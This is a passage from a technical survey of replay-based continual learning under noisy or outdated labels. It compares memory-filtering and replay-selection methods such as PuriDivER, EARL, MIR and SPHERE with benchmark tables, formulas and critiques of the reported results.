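| CIFAR-10, 40% class-to-class | 25.2% | 36.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
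| WebVision, 14 classes | 19.3% | 33.0% | 48.0% | 40.0% |

The filter is essential under heavy random noise. When annotators confuse similar classes, adding it to label-free training raises accuracy by less than a point, and on WebVision it lowers accuracy by eight points. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to abstract classes such as "Spiral" and "Cinema", whose images have too little in common to form a clear cluster. WebVision is the only one of these data sets with real label errors, so this result seriously limits the case for filtering the memory.

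The filter assumes that the correct examples form the largest cluster under each label. This can fail for classes with few examples. In the imbalanced CIFAR-10 set, about 220 images from the largest class carry the smallest class's label, compared with 30 correct ones. The wrong images would probably form the largest cluster, and the filter would then discard the correct ones.

The method also needs a lot of computation, roughly 7,000 training steps each time the buffer fills. With a buffer of 500 images, 10,000 images per task and batches of 32, that is about 448 times as many steps as a single pass through the data.

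### Asking the neighbours

Hurtado, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues, in *Memory Population in Continual Learning via Outlier Elimination*, use a simpler test of agreement. At the end of a task, their method finds each example's $N$ nearest neighbours in the current network's features and computes the share that have the same label:

$$H(x,y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y]$$

It rejects every example whose $H$ is below a threshold, then fills the memory at random from the rest, with the same number of places for each class. The random draw preserves some diversity among the examples that pass.

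How well such a test works depends on the kind of noise. Suppose an image's ten nearest neighbours all belong to its true class, and the test requires at least five of them to have the same label as the image. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, an average of six neighbours have the same label as a correctly labelled image, which passes 83% of the time. For a mislabelled image the average is below one, and it almost never passes. Suppose instead that annotators label 40% of the cats "dog" and 40% of the dogs "cat". An average of four neighbours then have the same label as a mislabelled cat, which passes 37% of the time. By the formula above, 23% of the admitted labels are wrong.

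Hurtado and colleagues added no wrong labels in their main comparison, so their results concern outliers in ordinary data. With five stored images per class on CIFAR-100 and ten epochs per task, accuracy was 19.1% with the neighbour test, 17.7% with herding, which keeps the examples closest to the class average, and 15.6% with reservoir sampling. The neighbour test's advantage over herding shrank as the memory grew. The method suits a tiny memory, in which typical examples are more useful than unusual ones. The test would reject a correctly labelled image of a rare kind if it sat among images of another class, as such images may.

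### One score for purity and diversity

PuriDivER, the method of Bang and colleagues, tries to balance the two aims by ranking stored examples with a single score. The score combines how likely the label is to be correct, judged by the loss, with how much the example's features differ from those of others. The method can therefore drop a low-loss example if the memory already holds many like it. When training on the memory, it separates doubtful examples from the rest by their losses, as DivideMix does. It then corrects the labels of some doubtful examples and uses others as unlabelled data.

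Chen (2024), in *Data Stream Sampling with Fuzzy Task Boundaries and Noisy Labels*, left out both the diversity term and the relabelling. Chen's method, Noisy Test Debiasing (NTD), works on blurry tasks like those of Bang and colleagues. It takes one training step on each incoming batch and adds the examples to the memory. If the memory exceeds its limit, the program finds the label with the most stored examples and discards the one with the highest average loss

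$$\bar{\ell}_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \ell(\pi(x_i), \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $\Pi$ is a set of alterations, such as flips and crops. A network may predict a wrong label for one version of an image by chance, but it is less likely to do so for every version.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five noise settings each, NTD's accuracy ranged from 1.1 points below PuriDivER's to 4.3 points above. Many of these differences are about as large as the variation between the three runs, but NTD should have done clearly worse if diversity and relabelling were essential. NTD also took 1.4 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.4 for PuriDivER, and used less than a fifth of the graphics memory while training on the stored examples.

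Purity was also similar at 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, where 97.1% of the labels in NTD's memory were correct, compared with 96.1% in PuriDivER's. NTD had a clearer advantage with 40% class-to-class noise, at 87.9% against 79.7%. Chen also reports 100% purity for both methods on WebVision and Food-101N, which is hardly credible. These data sets don't come with a verified true label for every image, so the program probably compared the given labels with themselves.

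CNLL, which Nazmul Karim and colleagues introduced in 2022, moves examples through several buffers. A large buffer collects the stream, and the small-loss rule divides its contents into clean and noisy examples. The network learns from the clean examples with their labels and from the noisy ones without using their labels. The original design lets these buffers grow, so its memory is not strictly bounded.

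Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be with You*, ran CNLL on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. With room for 2,500 examples in total, accuracy fell from 38.1% after one epoch per task to 35.5% after 50. With unlimited memory, the drop was larger, from 57.3% to 43.4%. They attribute this to memorisation of the wrong labels, which makes the small-loss rule unreliable.

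### Pausing replay so that wrong labels stand out

The problem is worst for stored examples, because the network trains on them repeatedly. When Millunzi and colleagues trained a network on the second task of noisy CIFAR-10, its losses on correctly and wrongly labeled examples from the first task soon became indistinguishable. After that, a program could no longer use the losses to find wrong labels in the memory.

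Alternate Experience Replay makes the losses informative again by deliberately letting the network forget. It alternates between two kinds of epoch:

1. In a learning epoch, train on new data and stored examples together, and leave the memory unchanged.
2. Before a forgetting epoch, save the network's parameters.
3. During that epoch, train only on new data. The loss on stored examples with wrong labels tends to rise quickly, while the loss on correct ones stays low. Use these losses to update the memory.
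4. Restore the saved parameters, so that the network does not keep the damage, and return to step 1.

A network can retain a correct label without rehearsal because patterns shared by many examples support it, whereas a memorised wrong label conflicts with those patterns. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for a linear classifier that first fits noisy data and then trains on a clean set. With high probability, the classifier flips its predictions on the mislabelled examples but keeps those on rare, correctly labelled ones. The theorem does not guarantee the same result in the replay experiments, where the later data have different classes and contain wrong labels of their own.

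The method admits only the 25% of each new batch with the lowest losses. To make room, it discards stored examples in one of two ways. Among examples from the current task, it is more likely to discard those with high losses, which are probably mislabelled. Among examples from past tasks, it is meant to be more likely to keep those with high losses, on the assumption that earlier filtering has removed the wrong labels and that the remaining hard examples are valuable. The printed formula for past tasks does the opposite. It gives every example a negative score and divides by the sum of those scores, so the minus signs cancel and high-loss examples become more likely to be discarded. The program presumably computes the probabilities differently.

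The table shows what each part contributed on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise and a memory of 2,000 examples. The baseline is ER-ACE, a replay method whose loss reduces the bias towards new classes.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 11.7% |
| With the strict admission rule | 20.0% |
| With admission rule and separate discarding rules | 21.7% |
| With admission rule and pauses | 24.2% |
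| With all three | 26.3% |

The strict admission rule provides more than half of the total gain. The pauses add about four points. The special loss adds about as much, since the full method reaches 22.0% without it.

In their 2026 follow-up, *EARL*, Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues also measured purity, the share of correct labels in the memory. At 60% noise, purity was 44% when the method admitted everything, 87% when it rejected three quarters of each batch and 90% when it rejected nine tenths. Accuracy rose from 15.3% to 26.3% and then 30.7%. At 40% noise, rejecting three quarters already gave 98% purity, and stricter filtering brought no clear gain. Setting the cut-off with two Gaussians gave only 73% purity at that noise level. With such a small memory, rejecting a large fixed share of the stream worked better than estimating which labels were wrong.

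The 2024 experiments also included a modified PuriDivER that updates its memory only in the first epoch of each task. On CIFAR-100 at 40% symmetric noise, it reached 37.6%, while the pausing method reached 38.6%, or 40.3% with extra training on the memory at the end of each task. Training on all the classes together, without any protection against noise, gave 38.5%. The modified PuriDivER, which includes extra training on the memory, was slightly ahead of the basic pausing method at 60% noise and in both class-to-class settings. With a similar step added, the pausing method led in those settings too.

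The pausing method does not work on a one-pass stream. It goes through each task 20 to 50 times on most of the image data, so it must keep the task's full data until the task ends. It also needs a signal when each task ends. Because it restores the parameters after every forgetting epoch, only half of the epochs improve the network.

### Smaller gains on human errors

The EARL study used almost the same procedure to compare ER-ACE with and without EARL on two versions of CIFAR-100 with more realistic label errors. One version, CIFAR-100N, has labels from paid workers. The other has labels from CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

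| Source of the errors | Noise rate | 500 places: without | with EARL | 2,000 places: without | with EARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, CIFAR-100 | 40% | 12.6% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 40.4% |
| Paid workers, CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 25.5% | 30.7% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 35.3% | 30.5% | 33.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| People, ANIMAL-10N | 8% | 31.9% | 34.2% | 37.3% | 38.7% |

With 2,000 places in memory, EARL gained 18 points on random errors but fewer than four on human errors at the same noise rate, partly because the human errors did less damage to begin with. They may also be harder to detect. In a separate test, networks forgot random wrong labels after about 16 epochs of further training, but CLIP's mistakes only after about 39. An image that CLIP mislabels probably resembles the class it was assigned to, so the wrong label fits better with what else the network has learned.

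On CIFAR-100N, the pauses themselves added little accuracy. With the same rules for admitting and discarding examples, they raised it from 29.8% to 31.3% with 500 places in the memory and from 38.0% to 38.8% with 2,000.

EARL barely reduced accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-100 with no added noise and a memory of 2,000 examples, it reached 49.8%, compared with 50.1% for ER-ACE. It was one point ahead at 5% symmetric noise and four points ahead at 10%. With simulated annotator confusion between similar classes at a rate of 40%, EARL raised accuracy from 20.9% to 30.3%, a gain about half as large as on symmetric noise.

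EARL can also help pretrained networks. On satellite images with 40% symmetric noise, it raised the accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer from 76.4% to 93.6%. On skin lesions, the gain was smaller, from 52.2% to 56.0%. In a sequence of six language tasks with 40% noise and 5,000 stored examples, purity rose from 64% to 90% and accuracy from 54.9% to 63.0%.

A memory with only correct labels doesn't protect the network from wrong labels in the new batches. ErrorEraser (2025) instead tries to remove what the network has already learned from wrong labels.

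### Why the gains are hard to compare

The table collects one or two results for each method that has comparable figures. Gains are in percentage points.

| Method | Data and noise | Places in memory | Baseline | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Purified Replay | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 500, plus 500 temporary | Reservoir, 18.5% | 43.0% | +24.5 |
| Self-Purified Replay | WebVision, real errors | 1,000, plus 1,000 temporary | Same method without filter, 48.0% | 40.0% | −8.0 |
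| PuriDivER | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 2,000 | Reservoir, 14.6% | 24.4% | +9.8 |
| CNLL, 50 epochs | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 2,500 in total | Alternate Experience Replay, 67.1% | 35.5% | −31.6 |
| NTD | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 2,000 | PuriDivER, 33.6% | 35.2% | +1.6 |
| Alternate Experience Replay | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 2,000 | Reservoir, 14.6% | 38.6% | +24.0 |
| EARL | CIFAR-100N, 40.2% human errors | 2,000 | ER-ACE, 34.7% | 38.5% | +3.8 |
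| Neighbour test | CIFAR-100, no added noise | 500 | Reservoir, 15.6% | 19.1% | +3.5 |

The baselines vary in strength and the streams differ, so the same method can score very differently from one study to another. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise and 2,000 places, PuriDivER scored 33.6% in Chen's experiments, 24.4% in Millunzi and colleagues' 2024 experiments and 17.5% in the EARL study. This 16-point range is larger than half of the gains in the table.

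Chen used five tasks with overlapping classes and trained for one pass through the stream, then 256 epochs on the memory. Millunzi and colleagues used ten tasks with separate classes and 50 epochs per task, which suits their own method but not PuriDivER. Their two studies have nearly the same set-up, but PuriDivER's average forgetting was 18 points in the 2024 study and 64 in the later EARL study. The EARL study may have omitted PuriDivER's final training on the memory.

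CNLL's large deficit has a similar cause. It was designed for one pass and growing buffers, but the comparison allowed 50 epochs and fixed the total buffer size. The same applies to Self-Purified Replay, which scored 26.3% when rerun in that setting, compared with 43.0% in its own one-pass experiments. These reruns show that the one-pass methods don't transfer well to repeated training, but they don't establish which method is best on a stream.

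### Waiting for better labels

Some labels become more accurate over time. Security companies often label a program as malicious or harmless by combining the verdicts of many antivirus engines, and those verdicts can change for weeks or months after the program first appears. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) uses this improvement in a malware detector.

SEED divides the data by month. In the early months, it has labels for a small share of the programs, usually 20%. It matches each unlabelled program with a similar labelled one and trains the network to give both the same prediction. In later months, no labels arrive automatically, so SEED selects programs for a human analyst to label, 100 per month in the main tests. The replay memory keeps all labelled examples from the early months and grows slowly after that, with no fixed size limit.

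Under the delay rule, SEED waits one, three or eleven months before adding newly labelled programs to the memory and retraining the detector with them, on the assumption that their labels will have improved by then. This makes wrong labels less likely to enter replay, but it also keeps recent examples out of the memory.

The researchers tested the rule by flipping 10% to 80% of the labels. They measured how well the detector recognised malicious programs in later months, using the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over time. A perfect detector scores 1, while guessing would score about 0.1 on APIGraph, a collection of Android apps of which about one in ten is malicious. The table shows results with 20% of the early data labelled.

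| Flipped labels | Stored at once | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.907 | 0.902 |
| 40% | 0.455 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.868 |
| 60% | 0.125 | 0.883 | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| 80% | 0.087 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.806 |

Without flipped labels, SEED scored 0.930 in the main tests. A delay recovers most of the score lost to flipped labels, but waiting longer than three months does not help. On APIGraph, scores were lower with the 11-month delay than with the shorter ones at nearly all noise rates and shares of labelled data.

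The experiment seems to have restored the true labels after every delay. With 80% of the labels flipped, a one-month delay raised the score from chance level to 0.877, which would be very hard unless nearly all the labels were correct by then. If the experiment did restore them, a longer delay could only do harm, and the results show how much waiting hurts performance but not how quickly real antivirus labels improve.

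On BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs, scores did not consistently rise or fall with longer delays. With 5% of the early data labelled and 40% of the labels flipped, scores were 0.717 without a delay and 0.795, 0.754 and 0.786 with delays of one, three and eleven months. With 10% labelled and 20% flipped, storing examples immediately scored 0.824, better than any delay. BODMAS has only seven months of data after the early period, so an 11-month delay would run past the end of the data, which makes those figures hard to interpret.

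In practice, the best delay depends on how fast labels improve and how fast old examples become outdated. Suppose 40% of new labels are wrong and the error rate halves every month, while 5% of the remaining examples become irrelevant each month because malicious software changes. After $\Delta$ months, the share of examples that are both correctly labelled and still relevant is

$$\left(1 - 0.4 \cdot 0.5^{\Delta}\right) \cdot 0.95^{\Delta}$$

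This is 60% with no delay, 76% after one month, 81% after three and 57% after 11. If 10% become irrelevant each month, the figures are 60%, 72%, 69% and 31%, so one month is the best of the three delays. An 11-month delay is worse than none in both cases, even though almost every label is correct by then.

The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a new family of malicious software does most of its damage in its first weeks, when a delayed memory has no examples of it. A program could immediately store a few recent examples that an analyst has checked carefully, and delay only the doubtful ones.

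## What replaying kept examples does to learning

A program that replays stored examples adds a second gradient to each update. In the general form that Sun and colleagues use in their work on spatial coherence, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left[g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, g_j\right]$$

Here $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the average loss on the new batch, $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on stored example $j$, $\lambda$ is the overall weight of replay, and $w_j$ is example $j$'s share of replay. Under uniform replay, every $w_j$ equals $1/m$. Most programs draw a few stored examples at each step instead of using all $m$, which gives the same update on average.

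For a small step, the loss on stored example $i$ changes by about

$$-\eta\left(g_i\cdot g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_{j} w_j\, g_i\cdot g_j\right)$$

If $g_i\cdot g_{\text{new}}$ is negative, training on the new batch alone would raise the loss on example $i$. The replay term usually lowers it, because the gradient of example $i$ has a positive dot product with itself and with the gradients of similar stored examples. For example, if $g_i\cdot g_{\text{new}}$ is −0.3, the weighted sum is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss falls by $0.2\eta$ instead of rising by $0.3\eta$.

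Replayed examples also affect the network more as it forgets them, because the cross-entropy gradient is larger when the predicted probability of the correct label is lower. If training on new classes lowers that probability from 99% to 40%, the size of the gradient on the label's logit rises from 0.01 to 0.6.

### A wrong label shown 640 times

The same mechanism preserves wrong labels. If a memory holds the same 500 examples throughout training and the program replays 32 of them at each of 10,000 steps, it replays each example an average of 640 times, including any that are mislabeled.

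If each step also uses five new examples, the stream supplies 50,000 examples, each shown once. At a noise rate of 20%, 10,000 of them have wrong labels. In comparison, 16 mislabelled examples in the memory are shown 10,240 times in total, more than all the mislabelled examples in the stream combined.

A stored example's influence also depends on how the program averages the losses. If it averages new and replayed examples separately and weights the two averages equally, each new example counts for 1/5 of its average and each replayed one for 1/32. A stored example then has 100 times the total weight of a new one instead of 640 times.

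The gradient of a wrong label also shrinks once the network has memorised it, so later replays change the network little unless correctly labelled examples have lowered the label's predicted probability. When that happens, the gradient grows and the next replay raises the probability again, which keeps the label memorised. A wrong label that appears only once in the stream isn't reinforced in this way, which is why it is so important to keep wrong labels out of the memory.

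### Replaying the examples most at risk

Uniform replay spends many showings on examples that the network is in no danger of forgetting. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, proposed replaying the examples that the next update would harm most. Their method, MIR, works as follows:

1. Take a trial step on the new batch alone, giving the parameters $\theta^v$.
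2. Draw a random set of stored examples (50 in the main tests).
3. Compute how much the trial step raises the loss on each one:

$$\delta_i = \ell(z_i;\theta^v) - \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

4. Undo the trial step, then train on the new batch together with the stored examples that have the largest $\delta_i$.

For a small step, $\delta_i$ is about $-\eta\, g_i\cdot g_{\text{new}}$, so MIR chooses the examples whose gradients most oppose the new data.

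The table compares MIR with random replay on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks. Each step used 10 new and 10 stored examples, and the network saw the stream once. Forgetting is in percentage points.

| Stored per class | Accuracy: random | MIR | Forgetting: random | MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.5% | 29.8% | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| 50 | 33.1% | 40.0% | 35.4 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 41.3% | 47.6% | 23.3 | 17.4 |

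MIR helped less on MiniImagenet, a longer stream of 20 tasks. Forgetting fell from 23.5 to 18.0 points, but accuracy rose only from 24.7% to 25.2%.

These streams had no added label noise, and MIR's rule is risky when labels are wrong. Suppose the network has memorised a stored image of a dog labelled "cat" and gives that label a probability of 60%. If a new batch contains correctly labelled dogs, the trial step might lower the probability to 20%. This is an improvement, but it raises the loss on the stored example from 0.5 to 1.6, so MIR is likely to replay the wrong label and undo the improvement.

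Sun and colleagues tested a variant that draws stored examples with probability proportional to the rise in their loss. On CIFAR-100, with 2,000 stored examples and ten tasks, it hardly differed from random replay, even with clean labels (19.8% against 19.6%). With 60% symmetric noise, it reached 6.2%, compared with 5.1% for random replay. The large gain on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't carry over to every stream. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a related idea for language models, in which the loss on old text determines how much of it to replay.

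### Replaying old outputs as well as labels

A stored label records only the class of an image. The logits that the network produced for it contain more information, for example that a particular cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed storing these logits with the image and its label. Their method, DER++, fills the memory by reservoir sampling and minimises

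$$L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|z - h(x)\|^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits stored with the image $x$, $h(x)$ for the network's current logits and $y$ for the stored label. The first replay term keeps the current logits close to the stored ones, and the second is ordinary replay. Each term uses its own random draw from the memory.

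The label term is meant to correct bad logits. When a new class suddenly appears, the network still favours the old classes, so the first logits stored for the new class are misleading. But with noisy data, logits stored before the network memorised a wrong label might favour the true class, while the label term would push the network towards the wrong one.

DER++ did well in its original experiments, which trained for 50 epochs per task on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Tiny-ImageNet. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, took most of their settings from the original papers and also found that DER++ reached 30.9% on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored examples, compared with 22.9% for plain replay.

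In Sun and colleagues' one-pass experiments, however, DER++ did worse than plain replay on clean data, scoring 15.3% against 19.6% on CIFAR-100 and 9.8% against 16.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. This is probably because, in a single pass, many of the stored logits come from a network that has barely learned the class. Language models start out well trained, and for them *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that matching old outputs on replayed data caused the least forgetting, though the ordinary loss was only slightly worse.

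### SPHERE: comparing neighbours before replaying

SPHERE, which Sun and colleagues introduced in September 2026, addresses MIR's weakness with wrong labels. It starts from the same rise in loss, $\delta_i$, but averages it with the rises of nearby stored examples:

$$\tilde\delta_i = \frac{\sum_j K_{ij}\,\delta_j}{\sum_j K_{ij}} \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/\epsilon}$$

The distance $d_{ij}$ measures how far apart two inputs are in a feature space, and $\epsilon$ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. An example has a weight of 1 in its own average.

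Suppose the loss on a dog labelled "cat" would rise by 2.0. Its four nearest neighbours are correctly labelled dogs, each with a weight of 0.5 and a loss that would fall by 0.1. The weighted average is (2.0 − 0.2)/3, or 0.6. The losses on a group of correctly labelled horses in the memory would all rise by 0.8, so their average is also 0.8. MIR would rank the mislabelled dog first, while SPHERE would rank the horses first.

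Averaging helps only if the neighbours respond alike. If chance errors in the $\delta_j$ are independent and equally large, the weights in this example reduce their variance by a factor of 4.5. But averaging over dissimilar examples adds another error, and Sun and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for both effects.

SPHERE then turns the averages into replay weights. It starts with equal weights for all stored examples and shifts weight towards those with high averages, with a penalty for shifting it between examples that are far apart in feature space. This makes it harder for one extreme example to draw weight from the whole memory. SPHERE then mixes these weights with uniform ones so that every stored example still gets some replay.

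The researchers added SPHERE to plain replay, ER-ACE and X-DER, an extension of DER++. The table shows accuracy after a single pass through ten tasks with symmetric noise. The memory held 2,000 examples for CIFAR-100 and 4,000 for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Data and noise rate | Plain replay | with SPHERE | ER-ACE | with SPHERE | X-DER | with SPHERE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 0% | 19.6% | 20.9% | 20.4% | 18.7% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
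| CIFAR-100, 20% | 14.3% | 15.7% | 16.8% | 16.6% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 12.9% | 13.5% | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 5.1% | 8.0% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20% | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 17.5% | 18.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 40% | 7.4% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 12.8% |
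| Tiny-ImageNet, 60% | 3.3% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 8.2% |

SPHERE raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 points in all 12 comparisons with 40% or 60% noise. It had no clear effect on clean data, where it raised accuracy in three comparisons and lowered it in three. Those differences were at most two points, and the standard deviations between runs were one to five points.

SPHERE helped more with the classes the network was forgetting. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise and 500 stored examples, adding it to ER-ACE raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 38.8% and accuracy on the worst class from 11.1% to 19.2%. Average forgetting fell from 25.3 to 15.3 points.

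All these tests used symmetric noise, which suits the method because it scatters wrong labels among correctly labelled neighbours. If annotators mislabel a whole group of similar images the same way, the losses on those images rise together and the averages stay high. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule out such systematic errors. Like the neighbour test of Hurtado and colleagues, SPHERE could neglect a correctly labelled image of a rare kind that sits among images of other classes.

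### The least-replayed examples

Counting how often the program has replayed each example is simpler than computing losses, and in one study it worked better. In *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning*, Hayes and Kanan (2021) trained a network on visual puzzles in which it had to choose the missing picture in a grid from eight options. The puzzles came in seven layouts, which the network learned one after another. After ordinary training on the first layout, it saw each remaining puzzle once, together with 32 replayed ones. The memory had no size limit.

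Final accuracy was 75.2% with random replay, 77.6% when the program favoured puzzles with high losses, and 79.0% when it favoured those it had replayed least. Four other rules for choosing puzzles, based on confidence or on the time since the last replay, gave accuracies between 76.4% and 77.3%.

Random replay treats late arrivals unequally when the memory keeps growing. If a puzzle arrives when the memory holds $n$ puzzles, and the memory ends with $N$, the expected number of replays is about

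$$\sum_{k=n}^{N}\frac{32}{k} \approx 32\ln\frac{N}{n}$$

With seven equally large tasks, a puzzle from the first task gets about 62 replays, one that arrives when the memory is at half its final size gets 22, and one that arrives at 90% gets three. Favouring the least-replayed puzzles evens out these counts. This rule resembles Zhou and colleagues' usage penalty, which also did well by rotating through the data.

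The evidence for the lead over the loss-based rules is limited. Hayes and Kanan tested significance on 300 subsets of the test puzzles, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, and they ran only three task orders. When they balanced replay across the tasks, the least-replayed rule scored 77.1%, random replay 75.8%, and a rule that favours puzzles where the right answer only narrowly outscores the others 77.3%.

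They also note that selective replay had brought little benefit in image classification, where one earlier study measured an average gain of 0.46% on CIFAR-100. The puzzles all had correct answers. On a noisy stream, the least-replayed rule would not favour mislabelled examples as high-loss replay does, but it would still replay those in storage as often as the correctly labelled ones.

### When replay makes forgetting worse

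Replaying examples helps a model remember them, but it can also make the model forget others. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* for linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of the input's numbers. They assumed favourable conditions, with no noise and one set of weights that solves every task perfectly.

The basic construction needs only three examples. The first task contains A and B, and the second contains only C. A and C are orthogonal, so learning one doesn't affect the other, but B overlaps with both. Let A = (1, 0, 0), B = (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) and C = (0, 1, 0), with true weights (0, 0, 1). The correct predictions are 0 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. Training starts from zero and always moves to the nearest weights that fit the current data. The results are as follows.

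| Training so far | Weights | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Squared error on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | (0, 0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Task 2, no replay | (0, 0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.071 |
| Task 2, replaying B | (0.32, 0, 0.36) | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.102 |

Replaying B fixes the prediction for B but also changes the first weight, which makes the prediction for A worse. The total squared error on the first task is 44% higher than without replay. The damage can be much greater if A appears in many earlier tasks and B in only one. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues construct long sequences in which average forgetting shrinks towards zero without replay but stays at a fixed level with it.

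They also proved that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, so careless choice of the replayed example isn't the only cause. They found a similar effect in tests with neural networks, and a simple sequence of MNIST tasks on which replay can do harm.

These results show that replay can do harm, but not how often it does so in practice. In the same linear setting, enough replayed examples eliminate forgetting. Replay also can't hurt if the network would forget nothing without it. For two tasks, replay provably does not increase average forgetting if the weight changes that leave one task's predictions unchanged are at an angle of at least 45° to those that leave the other's unchanged.

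### Signal and memorised noise

A network may forget earlier tasks even if it replays every past example. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) analysed a small neural network that replays all its earlier data. Each input in their model combines a signal, which is the same throughout a task except that its sign indicates the class, with random noise that differs between examples. The labels are all correct, but the network can fit them by memorising each example's noise instead of learning the signal, and only the signal helps it classify new examples.

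Which of the two dominates for task $k$ depends largely on the signal that has accumulated from all tasks up to the current one, $m$:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{m} \alpha_p^3\, A_{p,k}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the strength of the signal in task $p$, and $A_{p,k}$ measures how similar the signals of tasks $p$ and $k$ are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The cube comes from the network's activation function and makes strong signals count for much more than weak ones. A task with twice the signal strength of task $k$ and a similarity of 0.3 to it adds 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 times as much as task $k$ itself.

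If the sum is large enough relative to the noise, replay lets the network learn a task that it failed to learn at first. Otherwise, the network can learn a task and later forget it almost completely, even though it still trains on all of that task's data. Ding and colleagues conclude that tasks with strong signals should come early, because the network replays them at every later stage. In simulations with three tasks and a similarity of 0.3, the weakest task's signal eventually outgrew the memorised noise when the strongest task came first, but not when the order was reversed.

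The theory doesn't cover wrong labels or a limited memory. It suggests that storing more data is not enough when the inputs are poor, since a network can also memorise the accidental details of a blurred image. This risk is probably greater with a few hundred stored examples, because the network sees the same details repeatedly.

### When stored examples go out of date

When the right label for an input changes, as when users come to regard a newsletter as spam, the memory still holds the old label. Replay then amplifies the outdated label, just as it would a wrong one, while new data trains the network toward the new label. If both have equal weight, the network settles at a probability of 50% for each label.

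The inputs can also go out of date while the labels stay the same. A factory might replace its cameras, so that the stored pictures of a fault no longer look like new ones. Ashrafee and colleagues write the combined gradient for such a class as

$$(1+a)\,G_{\text{new}} + (1-a)\,G_{\text{old}}$$

where $G_{\text{new}}$ and $G_{\text{old}}$ are the average gradients on new and outdated examples, and $a$ is the share of the stored examples that are up to date. If none are, the two gradients have equal weight, and if they point in opposite directions they largely cancel out. With reservoir sampling, if a class arrives at a steady rate and changes halfway through the stream, about half of its stored examples are still outdated at the end.

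Their remedy, Adaptive Memory Realignment, has three steps:

1. When a known class reappears, compare how uncertain a fixed, pretrained network is about the new images and the stored ones.
2. If the two distributions of uncertainty differ enough, discard all stored images of that class.
3. Fill the free places with newly labelled images of the class.

They tested it by bringing back earlier classes with heavily altered images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with plain replay.

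| Stored examples | No change | Two changes, no remedy | Two changes, memory realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.4% | 29.3% | 49.3% |
| 5,000 | 66.2% | 36.1% | 65.3% |

The changes lowered accuracy by five points with the small memory and by 30 with the large one. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a larger memory ties the network more closely to old images. The larger memory still ended with higher accuracy, so these results don't support storing fewer images.

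Part of the recovery comes from extra labels. The version without a remedy used no newly labelled images of the changed classes, while realignment used 125 per class with the small memory and 1,250 with the large one. With room for 500 images in memory, realignment exceeded the accuracy reached when no classes changed. Removing outdated images could not achieve that alone. A fairer test would give both versions the same new labels.

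Realignment also failed on Tiny-ImageNet with a 500-example buffer, where accuracy stayed at about 6%. Ashrafee and colleagues warn that the detector may miss gradual changes. Discarding all of a class's stored images can also remove some that are still useful, for instance when a new variety of the class appears alongside the old one.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

A network can classify its stored images correctly and still fail on slightly altered ones. Rezaei and Sabokrou (2024), in *Continual Learning*, trained networks on normal images and then tested them on versions with added noise, blur, snow or fog. On CIFAR-100, averaged over three memory sizes, accuracy with plain replay fell from 19.2% on normal images to 3.4% on corrupted ones.

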